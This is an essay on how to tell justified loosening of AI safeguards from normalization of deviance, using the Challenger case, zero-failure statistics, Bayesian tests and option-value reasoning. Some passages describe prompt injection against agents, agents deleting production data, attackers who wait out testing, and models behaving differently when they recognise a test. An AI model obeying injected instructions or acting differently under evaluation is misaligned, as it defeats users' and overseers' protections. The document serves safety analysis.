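# Telling justified relaxation of AI safeguards apart from normalization of deviance

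## Why loosening a safeguard does not by itself show drift

A safeguard on an AI system is a rule, filter, test, monitor or commitment meant to lower the chance or size of harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and many also run a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that flags risky requests or answers. Many test new models for dangerous abilities before release and publish policies that tie those abilities to particular protections. A relaxation is any change that makes a safeguard weaker, narrower or easier to satisfy, such as Anthropic's narrowing of the biology filter on its model Claude Fable 5. The term covers both justified and unjustified changes, so it applies to a company that deletes a useless rule and to one that switches off an alarm because the noise annoyed people.

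Justified relaxation and normalization of deviance are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose a developer used to require two human approvals before an AI agent could change live software, and now requires one. It announces that experience has shown the second approval to be unnecessary. It would give this explanation whether it had studied what the second approver caught or its staff had simply got used to the risk.

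The second organisation went through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalization of deviance, the process by which an organisation comes to accept as normal what its own standards once counted as a danger sign. Drift here means a relaxation, or series of relaxations, that this process produces. A justified relaxation is one that the knowledge available at the time supported, whatever happened afterwards. Outcomes can mislead, because a drifting organisation can be lucky for years and a careful one can meet a hazard that nobody had reason to expect. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are prone to drift, but concedes that their revisions of their safety policies are also consistent with honest learning.

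### How a danger sign becomes normal

Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. She was looking for a case of organisational misconduct, and the official inquiry seemed to describe one. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that documents in the National Archives instead showed that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision procedure.

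The procedure ran in a cycle. When a shuttle came back with damage that the design had not predicted, officials formally recorded this sign of potential danger as a problem. Engineers then reviewed the evidence, worked out a cause and often made a small repair. Based on that review, officials formally accepted the remaining risk, and the next shuttle flew. If it returned safely, the damage they had just accepted became the baseline for the next review.

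That final step matters most in Vaughan's account. Each review compared the new damage with what the previous review had allowed rather than with the original design standard, so nobody ever had to approve the total departure from that standard. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) therefore treats the first decision as the critical one, when engineers who had expected no damage found some and judged it acceptable. A manager compared accepting the first anomaly to losing one's virginity, telling her, "You can't go back."

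The damage was to O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch them. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eaten 0.053 inches into one, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Engineers judged this tolerable because a second ring sat behind the first. In January 1985, after three freezing nights on the launch pad, gas got past a first ring and reached the second. Engineers set the episode aside because they thought such cold was unlikely to return. By mid-1985, erosion was turning up on every flight. The cold returned in January 1986, and the joint failed.

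Vaughan argues that competent people did not see the disaster coming because the warnings did not look like warnings when they arrived. After damage on one flight, several clean flights would follow, which suggested that the repair had worked. The cold-weather damage looked like a freak event. The regular erosion of 1985 is the most instructive case because engineers had predicted it. They had introduced a procedure to seat the rings properly and knew that it would make erosion more likely. When the erosion appeared, they took their correct prediction to mean that they understood the joint.

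NASA did stop flights to fix defects that could obviously destroy the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, as Vaughan points out in *System Effects*. But it could not stop for every anomaly. The shuttle was experimental and returned from every mission with unexpected wear on many parts, so it would never have flown if NASA had treated each instance as a reason to stop. Accepting some deviation was a normal part of learning how the shuttle behaved.

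Vaughan's most contested finding is that NASA's managers obeyed every launch-decision rule for the boosters from 1977 on, including on the night before the Challenger launch. The commission mistook some of NASA's terminology for signs of recklessness. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an aviation consultancy's summary of her research, gives the example of the "waiver", a formal NASA procedure that commissioners took to mean managers were arbitrarily waiving requirements. The Thiokol engineers who argued against the final launch had repeatedly recommended flying in the years before.

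The presidential commission judged the same history more harshly. It held that NASA had played down the joint problem in management briefings, and it noted that the 1981 erosion never reached the top-level review for the next flight. It also found that in 1977 a NASA engineer, Leon Ray, had called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". The record therefore shows more alarm than we would expect if everyone had sincerely believed the design was safe. Still, Vaughan's reading became more credible when a second shuttle, Columbia, was lost in 2003, after NASA had spent years growing used to foam breaking off the fuel tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), to which Vaughan contributed as a staff researcher, described the same sequence under different managers, in which accepting a problem once set a precedent for tolerating more. The board wrote that each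 decision, taken by itself, "seemed correct".

If that is right, good faith and complete paperwork do almost nothing to distinguish learning from drift, since drifting organisations have them too. Both histories also come from investigations of disasters. No commission investigates an anomaly that engineers accepted and that turned out to be harmless, so the shuttle cases show how drift works but not what share of relaxations are drift.

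### From shuttles to AI agents

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's term to AI products in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on the blog Embrace The Red. The software developer Simon Willison helped spread the term in a link post with the same title (Willison, 2025), where he connected it to his own worry that nobody would take a known weakness seriously until it had caused a headline-grabbing loss.

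Large language models, which power chatbots, now also run as agents that can execute commands, edit files or send messages. These agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document. An agent that reads the page during a task may carry them out as though its user had given them. Rehberger therefore treats a model's output as untrusted, meaning that access checks and similar controls belong between the output and anything it can affect. He argues that vendors increasingly let untrusted output trigger consequential actions, find that it mostly goes well, and then cut back human oversight because "it worked last time". In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. As evidence, he cites agents that have formatted hard drives and wiped a production database, and vendors that promote agents while warning customers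 that the same agents might compromise their machines.

The warnings show that vendors know about the risk, but a company can knowingly accept a risk without normalizing deviance, as sellers of power tools do. Normalization also requires an earlier standard that eroded only because use had been uneventful. Long-standing security practice about untrusted input can serve as that standard, and Rehberger's description fits a vendor that dropped a human approval step merely because nothing had gone wrong. But another vendor might drop the same step after finding that users clicked "approve" without reading, and replace it with a working technical barrier. The two would ship similar products with similar warnings, which wouldn't show why each vendor had dropped the step.

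### Why some safeguards deserve loosening

Barkett and colleagues observe that safety standards for a new technology develop alongside its deployment, with no operating experience to draw on. Developers therefore write many safeguards before they know much, and a sensible developer errs on the strict side. If the first version included a margin for ignorance, part of that margin becomes unnecessary as developers learn more, so honest revision should often loosen the safeguard. This holds for a fixed system, but a more capable model can bring new hazards and require a wider margin, so last year's evidence may not cover it. Other safeguards remain after the threat has gone, such as a filter built around a trick phrase that no longer works on newer models.

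Strict safeguards also flag harmless requests, and when harmful requests are rare, these false positives can far outnumber the harmful requests caught. Suppose a classifier screens ten million requests, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Even that low error rate produces about 100,000 false positives, more than a thousand for each harmful request caught. Now suppose a narrower version cuts the false positives to 10,000 and catches 94 harmful requests. Whether the change is wise depends on what the one extra false negative, a harmful request that the classifier misses, could do. The old version may be justified if that request could contribute to a mass-casualty weapon, but it clearly isn't if the result would be a rude poem.

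A bad safeguard also does damage because people learn to work around it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, operators had come to handle routine anomalies informally because they could not keep treating each one as a potential crisis. Barkett and colleagues argue that by the day of the accident, the gap between written procedures and actual practice had grown so wide that operators could not recognise what was happening. NASA had a milder version of this problem before Challenger, when its engineers were working evenings and weekends to clear launch paperwork. Vaughan lists overloaded problem-reporting systems, which muted the signs of danger, among the faults investigators found at the agency.

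Refusing to relax an unworkable rule can itself produce normalization of deviance. Staff break the rule daily, nothing happens, and they learn that breaking rules is normal. Openly relaxing the rule and recording the change at least keeps the written standard in line with what staff do. The evidence for this is thin, because investigators reconstructed these habits after accidents and could not test whether simpler rules would have prevented them. People in a drifting organisation also sincerely believe that the rule is too burdensome, so their belief does not show that relaxing it is justified.

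### Four criteria as diagnostic tests

Outsiders therefore need signs that appear more often in justified relaxations than in drift. Four signs are obvious candidates, but the Challenger case shows how each can mislead a reader who accepts it too easily.

- **New evidence, as against mere absence of failure.** The organisation has learned something about the hazard or the safeguard, beyond the fact that no disaster has occurred. NASA's engineers had plenty of data and analysis. What they lacked was an explanation: in the words of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they "understood what was happening, but they never understood why." After the cold-weather damage of January 1985, getting proper temperature data stayed on the back burner.
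- **Reversibility.** The organisation can restore the safeguard before serious harm occurs, and would in fact do so. NASA could have stopped at any review. Precedent made stopping harder each time, and nobody can call back a launch.
- **Independent review.** Someone with no stake in the relaxation examines it and can block it. NASA had a four-tier review that was formal, adversarial and open to all, but the reviewers relied on the project's own engineers for information, and they ratified what those engineers had concluded. Its internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority. An outside panel was independent but inspected only at infrequent intervals.
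- **Conditions stated in advance.** The organisation has written down, before knowing the result, what would justify loosening the safeguard or tightening it again. The shuttle's design specification amounted to such a condition, since it allowed no erosion. When erosion persisted, NASA waived the requirement, as Retro Report's *Lessons From the Challenger Tragedy* recounts.

A criterion of this kind works like a medical test, where a positive result means little if healthy people test positive almost as often as sick ones. Its strength as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of justified relaxations that meet the criterion divided by the share of drifting ones that do. Under Bayes' rule, learning that a relaxation meets the criterion multiplies the odds that it is justified by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

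Suppose an observer thinks a relaxation is equally likely to be justified or drifting, and there are 100 cases of each. If 90 justified and 60 drifting cases meet a criterion, 90 of the 150 passes are justified. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a pass raises the observer's confidence that a relaxation is justified from 50% to only 60%. If only 10 drifting cases meet the criterion instead, 90 of the 100 passes are justified, the ratio is 9, and confidence rises to 90%. Only the pass rate of the drifting cases differs between the two examples, so a list of admirable organisations that met the criterion could not show which example applied.

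Failing a criterion can be more informative than passing it. In the weaker example, 10 justified and 40 drifting cases fail, so a failure lowers confidence that a relaxation is justified from 50% to 20%, while a pass raises it by only ten points. Confidence also depends on the starting odds. An observer who thinks only one relaxation in five is justified would reach just 69% after a pass on the stronger criterion.

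Several weak criteria can add up, but only if they supply separate evidence. Four independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would multiply to about 5 and raise an observer's probability that the relaxation is justified from 50% to roughly 84%. If one compliance office produces the evidence summary, the rollback plan, the reviewer's letter and the list of conditions, the four passes may be worth little more than one. The ratios can also fall over time. Once developers know that critics look for an outside reviewer, a drifting company can hire an agreeable one. If enough companies do this to raise the share of drifting cases that pass from 10% to 60%, a criterion that used to be decisive becomes weak evidence.

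## Probability theory: what a record without failures shows

Organisations often justify loosening a safeguard by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong. Statisticians can calculate how much reassurance a record without failures provides, and it is usually less than people expect. The record provides even less reassurance if the safeguard was active during that time.

### The rule of three

If a system causes harm with a fixed probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance that n uses in a row pass without harm is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians conventionally set this chance at 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If p were any higher, the chance of seeing harm at least once in n uses would be more than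 95%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand introduced doctors to this "rule of three" in their 1983 article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Winkler, Smith and Fryback revisit one of the article's examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002). A contrast agent that radiologists had used for years caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors then gave a new agent to 167 patients, and none of them reacted. The rule puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the two agents were equally dangerous, there would still be about a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients reacted. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated the warning in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no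 complications.

For an AI system with 10,000 clean uses, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. That may be good enough for a tool that sometimes loses a draft. But if people use the system a million times next month, a failure rate at that bound would produce 300 incidents. Supporting a bound of one in a million takes about three million clean uses, and a single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 million uses.

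### The bound with a safeguard in place

These figures describe the system as it ran, with its safeguards on. A company that wants to remove a filter needs to know what would happen without it. Let u be the rate of harm per use with the safeguard off, and let the safeguard block a share s of that harm. The rate with the safeguard on is then u(1 − s). The clean record bounds this protected rate at 3/n, so the bound on the unprotected rate is

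u ≤ 3/(n(1 − s)).

If the safeguard blocks 99% of harm and the system has run 10,000 times without a failure, the bound on the unprotected rate is 3/100, or 0.03, which is a hundred times weaker than the bound on the protected rate. Only one harmful event in a hundred would have got past the safeguard, so 10,000 protected uses provide only as much evidence about the unprotected rate as 100 unprotected uses.

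| Clean uses | Bound with safeguard on | Bound with it off, if it blocks 90% | Bound with it off, if it blocks 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 in 100 | 3 in 10 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The better the safeguard, the less its clean record shows about doing without it. If nobody knows what share of harm the safeguard blocks, the record puts no bound on the rate of harm without it, because a perfect safeguard would produce a clean record however dangerous the system was. The same arithmetic applies when a safeguard is weakened instead of removed, as in most relaxations. A filter that blocks 90% of harm lets through ten times as much as one that blocks 99%, so after 10,000 clean uses with the stricter filter, switching to the looser one raises the upper bound on the rate of harm from 3 in 10,000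 to 3 in 1,000.

The safeguard's log can fill some of this gap because it lists when the safeguard acted, but it doesn't by itself show whether the safeguard needed to act. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the car may not have needed to brake. To find out, an analyst has to use data logged before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened if the monitor had allowed the manoeuvre, and the answer depends partly on the simulation used.

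A developer that wants to drop the second of two human approvals could do something similar. It could collect every change that the second approver refused and work out what each would have done to the live software. If all of them would have been harmless, the developer would know that the refusals had prevented no harm, which a count of months without failures can't show. The log also has to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad found that when records count a monitor's errors without separating false positives from false negatives, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

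### Other ways the inference fails

The rule of three applies only to failures that somebody notices. If only a share d of failures are detected, the upper bound on the failure rate after n apparently clean uses becomes 3/(nd). With one failure in ten detected, 10,000 such uses support a bound of only 3 in 1,000. This matters a great deal for chatbots, because someone who obtains dangerous instructions has no reason to report it.

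It is also doubtful that the tests are independent. Ten thousand requests from a few customers who all use a system for the same task may test it little more than a few dozen varied requests would. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when an assessor doubts that tests are independent, more failure-free runs can eventually reduce confidence in the system, because closely correlated tests would also produce a very long unbroken run. The study found an exception for systems simple enough that they might contain no faults, but large language models are hardly that simple.

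Clean records also lose value when conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a self-driving car that had operated safely in a city in winter and would now operate there in summer. The assessor was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous. Under the most cautious assumptions consistent with that belief, 1,000 clean winter scenarios could replace only about 120 clean summer ones. More winter driving helped less and less, because it could not remove the doubt about whether the two seasons were comparable.

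In that example the car stayed the same. AI developers also replace the model, often with a more capable one, and a weak model may have a clean record only because it was weak. *AIR (2026)*, a study of incident response for AI agents, gave a coding agent risky instructions and found that in some categories no incident occurred because the agent often failed to carry out the risky behaviour. A more capable agent might carry it out when given the same instructions.

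Attackers can also change their behavior. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that a clean test period cannot establish a limit on the harm from an attacker who stays quiet until testing ends and keeps access afterwards. Loosening a safeguard can itself attract attackers. People who had given up on a well-defended system may return once they hear that a filter has been removed, so u may rise just as the developer starts to rely on the old estimate.

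### The limits of testing

Even under good conditions, failure-free testing gives limited evidence of future reliability. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered software whose failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate. After t₀ hours without failure, an assessor who started with no idea what the rate was should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give a one-in-two chance of another thousand, but only a one-in-eleven chance of another ten thousand.

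Civil aviation rules required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. An assessor with no prior knowledge of the software's reliability could give even odds of a billion hours without failure only after the software had already run that long without one, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine. Anyone who wants to make such a claim after a feasible test must therefore already have strong beliefs about the software's reliability. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor who wants to claim a median of a million hours before failure after testing for a thousand hours essentially has to believe that figure before the test begins.

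They then looked for something that could justify such beliefs, such as a development method that has always worked before. If an assessor knows only that the method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The same formula applies to an organisation that has relaxed ten safeguards without trouble and offers this as a reason to relax another. It gives a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh relaxation will go wrong. But it treats all eleven as alike, so it understates the risk if the organisation relaxed the safest ones first.

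Another candidate is gradual change, in which engineers alter a trusted design a little at a time and let each version build up a record. Littlewood and Strigini accept this where the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. But strengthening one part of a structure can shift strain to another part not built to bear it, and software fixes can introduce new faults. In some large systems, fixes eventually became as likely to make things worse as better. Small relaxations carry the same risk. A developer might loosen a filter because human reviewers will catch what it misses, then cut the reviewers because they rarely find anything. Each step may look minor, but together they remove most of the protection.

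This pessimism applies only to extreme requirements. Littlewood and Strigini thought that testing could support modest ones. A few thousand trials without a filter against rude poems may be enough to decide whether to keep it, but no feasible number of incident-free uses would be enough to decide this for a filter that blocks help with mass-casualty weapons.

### Building confidence from earlier confidence

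Companies nevertheless start small and expand as they gain experience. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) try to show when this is sound. They combine some initial, justified confidence in the system with its record of operation without mishaps to calculate a "confidence horizon", which is how much further the system can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit.

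A simple case shows where the confidence comes from. Imagine that engineers have analysed a design and are 90% sure that it cannot cause a mishap at all. To be cautious, they assume the worst about the other 10%. The worst possibility is a flaw rare enough to have stayed hidden so far, yet common enough to strike soon. Let x be the chance that a flawed system would survive n uses. After n clean uses, the chance that the next n will also be clean is

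(0.9 + 0.1x²)/(0.9 + 0.1x).

Whatever x is, this chance never falls below 97%, or below 94% for a future five times as long as the past. The assessor who began in ignorance would put these chances at 50% and 17%. Both assessors saw the same clean record, so the entire difference comes from the engineers' initial 90%.

Bishop and colleagues report a more realistic example of the same effect. It would take 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than average American drivers. This is roughly what the rule of three gives for a rate of one death per hundred million miles. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than this target would need 69 million miles. The prior confidence replaces about 200 million miles of driving, so it needs good evidence behind it.

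Such confidence is sometimes badly misplaced. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant, whose safety assessments proved wrong. Strigini (2025) works through an example in a workshop talk. If a safety case puts the mishap rate at one in ten million, but there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and the true rate is one in a hundred, the overall probability of a mishap is about one in a thousand. That is ten thousand times the claimed figure. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so claiming an even lower mishap rate would barely reduce the overall probability.

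The bootstrapping calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, and that mishaps are independent and are detected. One mishap would remove most of the confidence, since it would rule out the hypothesis that the system cannot cause one. Growing use also shortens the time the horizon covers. A horizon of three million uses lasts three years at a million uses a year, but three months at a million a month.

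Removing a safeguard changes the system, so a clean record under the old rules is not enough to show how long the system will run without failure under the new ones. A developer can instead loosen the safeguard for a small share of users, count only the uses that follow, and expand the change as that new record grows. The developer still needs a reason, before the trial begins, to think that the first step is safe.

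### Why a clean record still counts

A clean record is still evidence of safety, and ignoring it would be irrational. Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence is. If a safeguard blocks 99% of harm, a system that would cause harm once in every 100 unprotected uses has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 protected uses without causing any. A safer system, which would cause harm once in every 10,000 unprotected uses, has a 99% chance. The likelihood ratio is 2.7, so an observer who started at even odds should now be 73% confident that the system is the safer one. Without the safeguard, the more dangerous system would almost certainly have caused harm during those 10,000 uses.

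How much a record without failures shows also depends on what people knew beforehand. In the contrast-agent example, Winkler and colleagues imagine a doctor who expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the doctor's estimate of the risk falls to 0.022%, and the doctor is now 95% sure that it is below 0.11%. The rule of three gave a 95% upper limit of 1.8% because it leaves out this prior knowledge.

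Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as a best estimate. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three upper bound on the false-positive rate in Bayes' rule gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. Being cautious about the test's accuracy had made her risk look lower. Similarly, a developer that treated an upper bound of 0.03 as the actual risk of running without a filter might keep a useless filter forever, and its false positives would continue to affect users.

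A clean record can rule out gross danger and add to a case that rests on other grounds, but it is much less useful for telling justified relaxation from drift. Organisations rarely propose loosening a safeguard just after it has failed, so careful and drifting ones will usually both have clean records when they make the proposal. The likelihood ratio for a clean record is therefore close to 1.

### Evidence that does bear on loosening

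The most direct evidence comes from running the system without the safeguard where it can do no damage. A developer might let an agent work without human approval in a sealed copy of its software, filled with invented customer data. Each trial counts in full, so 100 trials without failures bound the rate of harm without the safeguard as tightly as 10,000 uses behind a filter that blocks 99% of harm. With 3,000 such trials, the bound falls to one in a thousand. However, the copy has to resemble the real environment, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

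Contained trials on ordinary requests are inefficient when harmful requests are rare. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, 10,000 ordinary requests will usually contain none, and a clean trial of a narrower filter may show only that nobody tried to get past it. A challenge test avoids this by feeding the filter harmful requests. If the filter blocks all 300 requests in such a test, the rule of three bounds its miss rate at 1%. Ordinary use would produce 300 harmful requests only after about 30 million requests. Multiplying the 1% bound by the share of requests that are harmful gives at most one missed harmful request per ten million requests, provided that the test requests resemble what attackers will send and that harmful requests do not become more common. The developer also has to repeat the test when the model changes. As Bishop and colleagues note for self-driving cars, nobody can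 estimate a monitor's effectiveness independently of the vehicle it monitors.

When failures are scarce, precursors can also provide evidence. These are events that come before harm and happen more often, such as an agent attempting a forbidden deletion that a later check stops. If one precursor in a hundred leads to harm, 10,000 uses without a precursor bound the rate of harm at 3 in a million, a hundred times lower than the bound from the absence of harm alone. But this ratio may change when the safeguard changes. For example, removing the later check would turn every attempted deletion into a real one. Experiments also show that people often find near misses, which are a kind of precursor, reassuring when they should be alarmed.

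The way an organisation counts precursors can also hide drift. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance (2024)* gives the example of a safeguard that disengages a machine-learned perception system when its position error grows too large. Operators relax the safeguard so that it disengages the system later than the original design required. The paper argues that they should still count failures to disengage against the original requirement. In its examples, the broad risk category stayed the same after the relaxation, which suggested that the change was acceptable, but a finer measure showed the risk rising. If the operators had redefined failure to fit the new rule, the count would have left out the extra failures. NASA's shuttle reviews had this weakness because their baseline shifted.

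Understanding why a safeguard is no longer needed can support relaxing it, even with very little data. Suppose a developer removes the human check on deletions because the agent no longer has permission to delete anything. If the permission system works, the agent can't delete files however it behaves, so the developer doesn't need thousands of uneventful trials to justify the change. Similarly, a developer can retire a filter built around a trick phrase after learning why newer models no longer respond to the trick.

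An argument from mechanism can also fail, because the safeguard may have been doing more than its designers knew. For example, the person who checked deletions may also have noticed when the agent was working on the wrong customer's account. Littlewood and Strigini observe that even formal proofs apply to a description of a system and its environment, and the description may be wrong. An argument from mechanism is therefore most convincing when it comes with a prediction that could fail, and a contained trial or challenge test confirms that prediction.

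### Whether one-way revisions reveal drift

Outsiders rarely see any of this evidence, but they do see published policies. Barkett and colleagues propose that researchers code successive revisions of these policies by direction. They expect procedural language to become more permissive over time if deviance is being normalized, and developers to qualify or strengthen their capability thresholds if they are learning. If this is right, a policy that only loosens would be a warning sign.

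A result from probability theory seems to support the idea. A person with calibrated beliefs cannot expect those beliefs to move, on average, in a particular direction, because anyone who expects to be less worried tomorrow should already be less worried today. For example, a developer might think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The developer's test comes back positive 90% of the time if the ability is present and 10% of the time if it is absent. There is a 26% chance of a positive result, which would raise the developer's estimate to 69%, and a 74% chance of a negative result, which would lower it to about 3%. Weighted by their chances, the two new estimates average exactly 20%, the developer's original estimate.

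The possible changes behind this average are lopsided, however. The developer's worry will probably fall, but the less likely rise would be much larger. When a danger is rare, a well-calibrated observer normally sees many small pieces of good news and, occasionally, a large piece of bad news. Most of the time, then, we should expect a short run of revisions by careful developers to be reassuring.

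A safety margin that covers ignorance adds to this pattern, because it shrinks as the developer learns more. Suppose a developer's mean estimate of a risk is 5 on an arbitrary scale, with a standard deviation of 3, and it sets its safeguard two standard deviations above the mean, at 11. If testing narrows the standard deviation to 2 and then to 1 while the mean stays at 5, the safeguard falls to 9 and then to 7. An outsider sees the developer relax its safeguard twice in a row, even though its mean estimate of the risk has not changed.

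Learning this much would usually move the mean as well. If the developer's beliefs follow a bell curve, the mean would typically shift up or down by about 2.8 points (the square root of 3² − 1²). The safeguard would end up stricter than 11 only if the mean rose above 9, which has about an 8% chance. About 92% of perfectly careful developers would therefore loosen their safeguards. Even if every drifting developer did too, the likelihood ratio would be 0.92, so an observer would learn almost nothing from seeing a developer loosen its safeguard.

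Rising capability, by contrast, calls for a stricter safeguard. If a new model raises the mean from 5 to 9, the safeguard should return to 11, even with the smaller standard deviation of 1. If the new model also restores the original uncertainty, the safeguard should be at 15. A developer that keeps loosening safeguards over several generations of more capable models is in effect claiming that its uncertainty has shrunk faster than the danger has grown. That may be true, but it is a much stronger claim than loosening safeguards on a fixed system would require, and outsiders can reasonably ask for the measurements behind it.

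The direction of revisions is more useful when researchers compare it with the news that came before. Barkett and colleagues suggest placing revisions on a timeline with safety incidents and competitive events, which would allow this comparison. A developer that learns should tighten its safeguards, sometimes sharply, after a bad test result or a serious near miss. A drifting developer tends to find a reason why the bad result doesn't count, as NASA's engineers did with the cold-weather damage of January 1985. If a developer only loosened its safeguards after several pieces of bad news, that would be real evidence of drift. If it has had only good news, researchers can't yet tell how it responds to bad news.

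## Decision theory: reversible steps, stated conditions and outside reviewers

A developer that knows roughly how much harm a safeguard prevents must still decide whether the protection is worth its cost. The basic rule is to loosen the safeguard when

C > Δp × L.

Loosening a safeguard is worthwhile when C > ΔpL, where C is the cost of keeping it, including the burden on users, Δp is how much loosening it would raise the probability of harm, and L is the loss if the harm occurs. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, applies the same comparison to a whole society. If nobody expects to learn anything more, adopting AI is worthwhile when b > μd, where b is the benefit, μ is the probability that the technology is harmful, and d is the damage if it is.

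The narrower filter in the earlier example produces 90,000 fewer false positives and one more false negative. If each false positive wastes a dollar of somebody's time, narrowing the filter saves $90,000. But if the filter guards against weapons, and one missed request in 10,000 would contribute to a disaster costing $10 billion, the expected loss from the extra miss is $1 million, and the developer should keep the stricter filter. A manager who put the chance at one in a million would calculate a loss of only $10,000 and narrow the filter.

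The answer therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure directly. A drifting organisation can follow the rule and still go wrong because its staff have concluded from uneventful months that Δp is tiny. It may also leave out losses that fall on other people. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that does not bear all the harm it does to wider society. If the developer in the weapons example would bear 5% of the loss, its own expected loss is $50,000, so narrowing the filter is profitable for the company even though it creates a net expected loss of $910,000 for everyone together.

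### Reversibility and option value

The simple rule treats the decision as final. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed why that matters, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument for a tract of land that someone can develop or preserve in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the future benefits become clear only when the second period starts. Preserving the land for now has extra value because the decision-maker can still choose either option after learning more.

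For a safeguard, let K be the future benefit of keeping it and R the future benefit of relaxing it. In Fisher's formulation, the option value is

E[max(K, R)] − max(E[K], E[R]),

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is the expected result of finding out which choice is better and then making it. The second is the result of choosing now, on averages alone. The difference is never negative.

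Suppose relaxing a filter would save 10 units per period but has a 10% chance of also causing 60 units of damage per period. The expected gain is 10 − 6 = 4 units per period, so the basic rule favours relaxing it. Suppose also that one period of study or use would reveal whether the change is harmful.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relax permanently now | 4 | 4 | 8 |
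| Keep the filter, study the risk, then decide | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Relax now, restore the filter if harm appears | 4 | 9 | 13 |

The 9 comes from a 90% chance of saving 10 and a 10% chance of keeping the filter and saving nothing. The option value is 9 − 4 = 5. If the change is permanent, the developer does better by waiting, even though the basic rule favours going ahead. If the developer can undo the change, it should go ahead at once.

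With these numbers, a permanent relaxation is better than waiting only if the chance of harm is below about 9%, while the basic rule would allow it up to 17%. If only real use would reveal the harm, a reversible trial can be worth running when the chance of harm is as high as about 29%. The developer would then accept an expected loss in the first period in return for what it learns. Gans also finds this possibility in his model.

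Whether the developer should learn by waiting or by trying depends on where the information comes from. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), society learns about risks over time, and gradual adoption is best. Gans assumes that harms surface only through use, which generally favours faster adoption. A developer that could run a challenge test in a sealed environment would learn without exposing anyone, so it has a weaker case for experimenting on its users. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning and point out that some side effects become visible only with time. A month-long trial of a looser filter would miss an attacker who needs a year to use what the filter let through.

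Small trials are safer, but they also provide less information. In Gans's model, the chance of detecting the harm from a harmful technology equals the technology's share of full adoption. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a relaxation is harmful and tries it on 5% of users, finding no harm should lower its estimate only to about 9.5%. To learn more without exposing more people, the developer would have to monitor those users much more closely than it monitors everyone else.

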